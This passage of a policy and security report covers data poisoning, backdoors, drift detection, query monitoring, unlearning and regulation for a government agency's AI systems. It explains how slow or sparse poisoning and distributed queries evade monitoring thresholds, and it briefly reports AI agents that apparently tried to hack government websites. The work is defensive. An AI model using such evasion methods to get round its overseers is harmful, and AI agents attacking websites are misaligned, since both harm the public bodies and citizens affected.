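An append-only log is designed to prevent deletion, but the NSA guidance accepts that organisations may need to remove old material from it. One solution is to encrypt each claimant's details with a separate key and put only the encrypted version in the log. Destroying the key then makes the details unreadable without breaking the chain of hashes.

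### Measuring drift

Data drift is a change over time in a deployed model's inputs, relative to its training data. A recession might bring the agency many claims from people who had recently been self-employed, and a model trained on few such claims could score them inaccurately.

The best test of a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but outcomes can arrive late. A bank may wait a year to see which borrowers default. In the meantime banks check whether their applicants still resemble the people in the training data, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the values of one entry on the form into bins and finds each bin's share of the training data (q) and of current records (p). The index adds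 up one term per bin:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

If 80% of claimants in the training data were renters and 20% were homeowners, and the split is now 70% to 30%, then

PSI = (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70 / 0.80) + (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.013 + 0.041 = 0.054

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical data, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The rise in homeowners from a fifth of claimants to nearly a third does not trigger an alarm under either convention.

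These limits are rules of thumb that take no account of the number of records or bins. With large datasets, formal significance tests flag changes that hardly matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a population of 100,000 moves from an even split between men and women to 50.5% and 49.5%. A standard test rejects stability because chance alone would produce a difference this large only 0.15% of the time.

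The index is practically useless for finding a backdoor. Suppose an attacker replaces 50 of the 100,000 training records, all in the larger bin, with records that fall in the smaller one. The split changes from 80/20 to 79.95/20.05, and the index is about 0.0000016. Random differences between two samples of claims would typically produce a larger value, about 0.00001, so lowering the alarm level would only cause false alarms. The index would reach 0.1 only if the attacker moved almost 14,000 records. Yet 50 poisoned examples were enough for some of the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one row was often enough against a random forest.

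The exception is a value that has its own bin and never appeared in the original data, because q is then zero and the index becomes infinite. A trigger that used a completely new entry could therefore set off the alarm, but an unusual combination of ordinary entries would not, because the analyst calculates the index for one entry at a time.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that other commonly used drift detectors also miss some patterns of change in data over time. Monitoring only the model's average score is also unsafe because two shifts in the population can cancel each other out, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out.

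### Does a sudden change mean an attack?

As a rule of thumb, the NSA guidance treats gradual changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt, large changes as more likely to be poisoning, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

The rule fits crude attacks like the one on the chatbot Tay, but a patient attacker can stay below any alarm that compares each model only with the previous one. In the earlier example of a gang that filed claims just under the threshold, the threshold rose from 50 to 52.9 at one retraining and to 55.1 at the next. An alarm set at four points would miss both steps. Comparing the latest model with the original would reveal the 5.1-point rise, but genuine drift also builds up over time and would set off this alarm too.

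Attackers who work slowly benefit when outcomes become known late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring fraud and risk models, warns that poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices it. It also describes fraudsters who copy the profile of legitimate customers, so the inputs look unchanged while the model gets worse at catching fraud.

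Data can change abruptly for innocent reasons. The guidance's examples of drift include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes who uses which files, and both could happen overnight. A new benefit rule would change the agency's claims just as abruptly.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that a backdoored model should still perform well on inputs without the trigger, so its measured accuracy may not change either slowly or suddenly.

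The rule is therefore more useful for deciding what to check first than for establishing what happened. After an abrupt change, the agency could check its calendar of new rules, forms and software before suspecting an intruder. To detect slow changes, it could keep a signed set of old claims with known outcomes, many of them close to the threshold, and score them with every new model. If a claim that always failed begins to pass, the agency should find out why. A random control group like DWP's would also help.

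### Limiting and watching queries

A rate limit caps how many queries a person or program may send in a given time. How much it helps depends on how many the attack needs. If the agency limited each employee to 200 questions or scores a day, the attacks described earlier would take one account this long:

| Attack | Queries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one record with LiRA | 1 | Same day |
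| Trying 20 possible values for a missing answer | 20 | Same day |
| Sending 10,000 altered versions of an extraction request | 10,000 | 50 days |
| Searching 24,000 possible backdoor triggers | 3.6 million | 49 years |

These times are calculated from the attacks' query counts, not measured on a working system. They still suggest that a query limit protects well against brute force but barely at all against a well-prepared attack on one person. Attackers can also split the queries across accounts. With 100 stolen accounts, the trigger search would take six months.

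Detection software looks for suspicious patterns, such as a series of questions that differ by one word, or repeated requests to continue the opening of a letter. NIST's draft also suggests checking inputs for system commands. Even a command that cannot run may produce a response that helps the attacker improve the next attempt.

Monitoring is difficult because innocent queries far outnumber attacks. If 5,000 employees each ask ten questions a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent questions raises about 500 false alarms a day. If five of the 50,000 questions are attacks and the detector catches four, fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. Looking for patterns across an account's whole history should reduce false alarms, but an attacker who knows this can vary the wording and wait between questions.

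Public websites have less information about their visitors, because visitors don't log in. Library and Archives Canada's *Technical strain affecting our search tools* attributes slow or failed searches to bots that collect its data, sometimes with hundreds of requests a minute. Bots that send so many requests are easy to spot, but less so if they spread the requests over many internet addresses. At 300 requests a minute over 1,000 addresses, each address would send only about one request every three minutes. AI agents are a newer source of automated requests. In 2026, some apparently tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, as Huamani and Burke report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Some also apparently tried and failed to hack Library and Archives Canada's site, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government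 website, research firm says* (2026).

### Recovering from poisoned data

Once the agency has good reason to suspect poisoning, it should isolate the model before looking for the cause. That means stopping automatic retraining, withdrawing the suspect's access, and saving copies of the parameters, data and logs as evidence. Caseworkers still have to process claims in the meantime. NIST's draft lists fail-safe procedures among its proposed controls, and for the agency these might be simple written rules plus a larger random sample of manual checks.

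The agency can quickly restore an older model, but the next retraining will bring the problem back if the poisoned data is still in the training set. The agency therefore also has to restore a signed dataset from before the attack. If an attack that began in March is discovered in December, returning to February's data discards nine months of genuine claims, including any new kinds of fraud. With good provenance records, the agency can instead remove only the suspect's labels and have other caseworkers decide those claims again.

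The agency should then train a new fraud model from scratch, since fine-tuning on clean data failed to remove the strongest backdoors in the research by Hu and colleagues. It can't do this for the assistant, which it bought, so it has to rely on the supplier for a clean version or switch to another model.

Repairing the model does not reverse its past decisions. If poisoning had raised the threshold from 50 to 58, claims with scores between those numbers would have passed without investigation. If it had lowered the threshold to 30, honest people would have waited for their money while caseworkers investigated them. The agency can run the logged inputs through the repaired model and have staff review every claim for which the two models lead to different decisions. This may also expose a backdoor, because claims that carry the trigger should show some of the largest differences in score and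 may share an odd feature.

Some errors will remain hidden because the agency has no findings on wrongly passed claims outside the random control group.

The agency then has to tell the people affected. Someone who lost money because of a corrupted score needs a corrected decision and an explanation, and other bodies that received the data or the model need a warning. After a leak, the agency may be unable to determine exactly who was affected. A log can record that an employee queried the fraud model 500 times, but not which former colleague the employee had in mind or how many records an outsider tested on a stolen copy.

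### Can a model forget?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The agency might use it when a claimant asks for their data to be deleted, or to remove the effects of poisoned records without fully retraining the model.

Retraining without the records is the surest method. Splitting the training data can make it cheaper, as in the voting defence, where each of 101 fraud models learns from its own part of the claims. To remove one claim, the agency retrains one model. If 25 false labels are scattered at random, they fall in about 22 parts:

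101 × (1 − (100/101)²⁵) ≈ 22

That is about a fifth of the work of retraining everything. With 500 false labels, nearly all 101 models would need retraining, so there would be almost no saving.

Fully retraining a large language model may be far too expensive, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning methods. A simple one adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the unwanted records, while continuing ordinary training on other records to preserve the model's abilities. This doesn't exactly reverse the original training, because every later adjustment depended on parameters that the unwanted records had helped to set. The method leaves traces of those records if applied too lightly and degrades the model's performance on similar records if applied too heavily.

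The strictest test compares the result with models retrained without the records. One formal definition resembles differential privacy. For every set of possible results S,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. A small epsilon means that nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the records. Proving this for a large neural network is very difficult, so developers usually test with attacks instead. They check whether membership inference still identifies the records, whether the model still completes their text, and whether it still does its normal work.

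A model can pass such tests and still retain the information. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning brought back book passages that a model had largely stopped reproducing. Unlearning that only teaches a model not to produce certain text could fail in the same way, so a developer should repeat the tests after further fine-tuning.

Unlearning can also draw attention to the records it removes. An attacker with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare their losses on each record, and the records whose loss rose most are probably the ones meant to be deleted.

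After a poisoning attack, the agency must also find the records to unlearn. Full retraining tolerates missed records better than approximate unlearning does. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not, so a developer who found 200 of the 250 and retrained from scratch without them would probably be safe from that attack. Approximate unlearning of the same 200 starts from a model that already has the backdoor, and the remaining 50 documents may be enough to preserve it.

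None of these methods affects copies outside the agency's control. The NSA guidance recommends securely erasing drives before reuse or disposal, but an agency can't erase an attacker's drive. Someone who has downloaded the parameter file can keep attacking the old version after the agency has retrained its own.

The agency can make some of the leaked details less useful by issuing new claim numbers, requiring extra checks before changing the bank account that receives a payment, and no longer accepting a date of birth as proof of identity. It has no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis or a record of a past fraud investigation.

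## What rules bind public bodies, and do they match the evidence?

Much of the official advice on protecting AI data is optional. In the United States, general information security rules bind federal agencies, but the documents written specifically for AI are guidance or drafts. The European Union has a binding law that names data poisoning, but its duties for systems like the benefits agency's fraud model do not start until December 2027.

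### How American law leads to security controls

If the benefits agency were an American federal body, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) would require it to protect its information in proportion to the harm a failure could do. Under NIST (2006), the agency would rate each system as low, moderate or high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether people can use the system when they need it). The highest of the three ratings would determine the system's baseline, the starting set of security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. If a leak of investigation records would be a high-impact event, the fraud model would need the high baseline, even if an outage would hardly matter.

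FIPS 200, the standard that directs agencies to the catalogue, is "compulsory and binding" under NIST's *Announcing Approval of FIPS 200*, except for classified information and national security systems. Contractors that run federal systems use the same standards. Agencies still have a lot of discretion, because NIST's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) Background* describes the standards as a way to manage risk rather than a "compliance checklist".

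The catalogue covers access, logging and encryption for any computer system. To adapt it to AI, NIST is writing overlays, which select controls for one kind of system and explain how to apply them. It plans separate volumes for predictive models such as the fraud model, for generative models such as the staff assistant, for AI agents, and for developers.

These volumes will probably not bind anyone at first. NIST plans to issue them as interagency reports, which, according to a 2012 draft of the catalogue, are mandatory only when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires them. NIST has also told organisations they may use as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

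### One control in the draft

NIST's January 2026 outline covers 11 sample controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. Least privilege is one of the five, so most federal agencies must apply it with or without an overlay.

NIST proposes no change to the least-privilege requirement. It adds an explanation that least privilege also covers models, pipelines and AI agents, and that organisations should "consider" giving each training pipeline and working model its own identity. An auditor would therefore have little basis for faulting an agency that considered separate identities and decided against them.

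The outline links least privilege to two kinds of poisoning in NIST's attack taxonomy but to none of the privacy attacks, which is odd because least privilege also makes leakage harder.

The six sample controls outside the moderate baseline would add further requirements. One would have agencies prevent working models from leaking their training data, and test for leaks more often when the data are more sensitive. Nearly 50 other controls, including provenance and differential privacy, appear by name only.

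The outline also assumes that every AI system is moderate-impact. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption, and it should, because a public body's most sensitive records could easily put a system in the high-impact category.

The drafts are late. NIST first aimed to publish one in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the date to between April and June 2026 in its January outline. By 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed nothing newer than that outline. NIST plans to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources.

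The project's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that existing laws keep their wording. NIST did not change its earlier documents either, so an official looking for the rules now has to search under both names.

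The taxonomy that the overlays use is also being revised. The overlays refer to attacks by their numbers in the 2025 edition, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks on AI agents. Comments on the draft close on 18 December.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

Six bodies from four countries wrote *AI Data Security*: the NSA, CISA and the FBI in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They addressed it to federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. It binds none of them. Its ten practices vary in how much protection they give:

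| Practice | What it can and cannot do |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Helps trace a bad record to its source, but a trusted source can still supply false records |
| Verify integrity in storage and transport | Hashes reveal later changes, but not poison that was there from the start |
| Sign data and revisions | Shows who approved a change, but not whether the change was honest |
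| Use trusted infrastructure | Slows intruders, but does not stop authorised users from misusing their access |
| Classify data and control access | Limits most of the attacks that need inside access, if the permission lists are right |
| Encrypt data | Protects a stolen disk or intercepted file, but not records opened by a logged-in thief |
| Store data on certified devices | Gives assurance about the encryption hardware only |
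| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Differential privacy gives a proven limit, at a cost in accuracy; masking gives none |
| Delete data securely | Clears the agency's own drives, but not copies elsewhere |
| Keep reassessing risks | Depends on which attacks the assessors try |

Most of this is ordinary data security, and the NSA and its partners acknowledge that AI data security depends on it. Engineers have tested hashes, signatures and encryption for decades. The problem is in the more detailed advice on external data.

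Under the guidance, curators of web datasets should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains "no malicious or inaccurate material" when they publish it. Model developers have an easier task because their certificate covers only data known to be compromised. A curator of 400 million captioned pictures cannot check them all, and existing checks miss clean-label poison. Curators can sign the certificate only because it is qualified by "to the best of their ability", and that qualification leaves the buyer with little assurance.

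The guidance also recommends that organisations without the resources for due diligence avoid web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. An agency can easily follow this for its fraud model. If it also applied the recommendation to suppliers' training data, it would rule out practically every commercial language model for the staff assistant. The guidance does not go that far, and only advises buyers to be cautious about models without assurances.

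Some of the technical advice also conflicts with the evidence. Outnumbering poisoned data with clean data does little against backdoors, and the rule of thumb that gradual changes are probably drift could lead an agency to overlook a slow attack. The recommendation to have several models reach a consensus has better support, because voting among models trained on separate data is one of the few defences with a proven guarantee. However, the guidance does not mention that this guarantee depends on how the developer splits the data, so an agency could train five models on the same poisoned claims and believe it had complied.

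### The Cyber AI Profile and Executive Order 14409

NIST's second AI project builds on its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to organising security work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first directly concerns an agency's training data. The Profile is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that, although it replaces no existing framework, it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for people suing over poor security.

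The Profile is not finished either. Comments on the preliminary draft closed in January 2026, and NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. NIST still lists the status of the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, as "Reviewing Comments". Participants at a January workshop said they worried that the Profile might not stay stable over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*).

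President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds agencies. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those whose AI agents unlawfully obtain data for a criminal purpose. It contains nothing on training data or poisoning.

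Eight days later, CISA issued a directive requiring civilian agencies to fix software flaws on timelines set by risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). This helps protect the claims database from intruders, but not from a dishonest caseworker, who can misuse it without exploiting a software flaw.

The order's other main measure is a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data. Answers from a few leading developers could give the government information that no agency can get by itself. But the reviews are meant to assess what a model can do in a cyberattack. The Service also warns that collecting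 sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. The benefits agency's fraud model would probably qualify, since it affects who gets paid and when. The staff assistant might not if it only finds guidance. An agency that builds its own system has the duties of a provider. An agency that buys one mainly has the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions, overseeing the system and keeping its logs.

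Article 10 governs training and test data. Providers must document the data's origin and original purpose, how they labelled and cleaned the data, and any remaining gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The duty to record the original purpose could have exposed the disagreement over Foresight, the NHS model trained on family doctors' COVID-19 data, before training started.

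Article 15 requires cybersecurity measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on training data (data poisoning), poisoning of pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, as happens when every unexamined claim is labelled honest.

The Act requires measures rather than clean data, so a provider can comply without promising the impossible, but the requirement is vague. Providers are supposed to get the details from European technical standards, and slow progress on these was a main reason the duties were delayed. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus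 on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use. It also let each country decide how far regulators can fine public bodies.

In the meantime, European agencies must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires security appropriate to the risk for any personal data, including claims in a training set.

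### Is a trained model personal data?

The GDPR also applies to the parameter file if the file counts as personal data. The agency would then need a legal basis for sharing the model, and people could ask to have their data erased from it.

In Opinion 28/2024, requested by Ireland, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that queries would produce such data, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They can look at how the developer selected and reduced the training data, and at tests of the model's resistance to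 membership inference, inversion and extraction attacks.

This approach fits the research well because leakage depends much more on how a model was trained than on its type. VaultGemma, trained with differential privacy, would have a strong case, while a model fine-tuned for several passes on unmasked hospital records would have a weak one. But the Board set no number for "insignificant" likelihood. Tests also cannot cover attacks that nobody has invented, so a model that passes in 2026 could fail in 2030 without any change to its parameters.

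In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about coded comments that a banking authority had passed to a consultancy. It held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because it matters whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. The ruling did not concern AI, but it suggests that the same model file could be personal data for the agency, which still has the claims, and anonymous for a recipient with no means of identifying anyone. That reasoning would not help an agency that published its model, since some of the people who downloaded it would know a claimant.

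Courts have also disagreed about what parameters contain. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies under copyright law. That month the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training pictures. The cases involved different models and concerned copyright, so neither settles the data protection question.

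### Britain and China

British public bodies must follow the UK GDPR, but the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models, and it later became the basis of a European technical standard. To help deal with poisoning, the code says developers who use public data should record each source, such as the web address, and when they collected it. If researchers later report that someone poisoned a site in March, the developer can check whether it collected data from that site that month. Developers can keep such records, even though they can't certify that the data are clean, and the records would shorten an investigation considerably.

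China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer it to the public to use lawful sources and improve the quality of their training data. The measures don't cover an AI assistant used only by staff inside an agency. The national cybersecurity standards committee added detail in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which tells developers to reject a source if more than 5% of it is unlawful or harmful content. People must also inspect at least 4,000 random items from the finished training set, and at least 96% of those must be acceptable.

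These are the kind of concrete numbers that Western rules lack, but they measure forbidden content, and poison is usually far rarer. Suppose a training set had 155 million documents, with 250 of them poisoned as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample would be

4,000 × 250 / 155,000,000 ≈ 0.006

The inspectors would therefore have less than a 1% chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. Another Chinese requirement bars the same person from both labelling and reviewing data in one labelling task. This is more useful against insiders, and the benefits agency needs the same separation of duties for its caseworkers.

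### Demands that run ahead of the tools

American drafts also contain requirements that agencies cannot yet meet. One monitoring control in NIST's outline calls for automated tools to identify attempts to poison a model. No tested tool reliably detects false labels from normal casework, or a backdoor designed to evade the detector. If NIST keeps this wording, agencies may buy a product sold as a poisoning detector and record the requirement as met.

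Other useful measures are largely missing from these documents. None calls for a second person to relabel a random sample without seeing the first labels, although this takes little work and catches errors as well as attacks. None sets a minimum test for leakage before a model leaves a secure environment. There are also few detailed rules for assistants that look up documents, and NIST's overlay for generative AI has not even reached the outline stage.

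Recovery from an attack is another gap. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work, including updating NIST's incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users. Until responsibility is clear, an agency that finds a backdoor in its assistant can rely only on its contract when it asks the supplier for a clean model.

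### General controls first?

Many security officials want agencies to get the basics right before they worry about AI-specific attacks. In September 2026, FBI officials stressed patching and other basics even as they warned that AI was strengthening attackers (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

Audits support them, including GAO's review of the Treasury's payments bureau. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reported significant gaps in 58 critical government systems that independent assessors had reviewed. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that government auditors found federal agencies had failed to take mandatory steps to protect operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. None of these audits covered training data, and no public audit appears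 to have checked an agency's AI system against the joint guidance or the NIST outline.

The known incidents support the same conclusion. The emailed Treasury spreadsheet, the Social Security data on an unapproved server and the flood victims' records in ChatGPT all involved people sending out files they could already open. The Treasury bureau was already required to apply least privilege when it mistakenly let a DOGE employee change payment data, so a better-written AI overlay would not have prevented that error.

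Agencies would need AI-specific controls even if the general ones worked well. An agency could meet every requirement in the high baseline and still train a model on false labels that carry valid signatures, install a supplier's backdoored model, or answer a query that reveals whether someone's neighbour was investigated. In each case the software would be acting within its permissions. The small number of recorded attacks is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone is checking for them.

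An agency with a limited budget should probably fix its access lists and logs first, because they protect all its systems and later AI checks depend on them. It can also label a random sample of claims a second time and test for leakage on withheld records now, since neither requires new technology or a finished standard.
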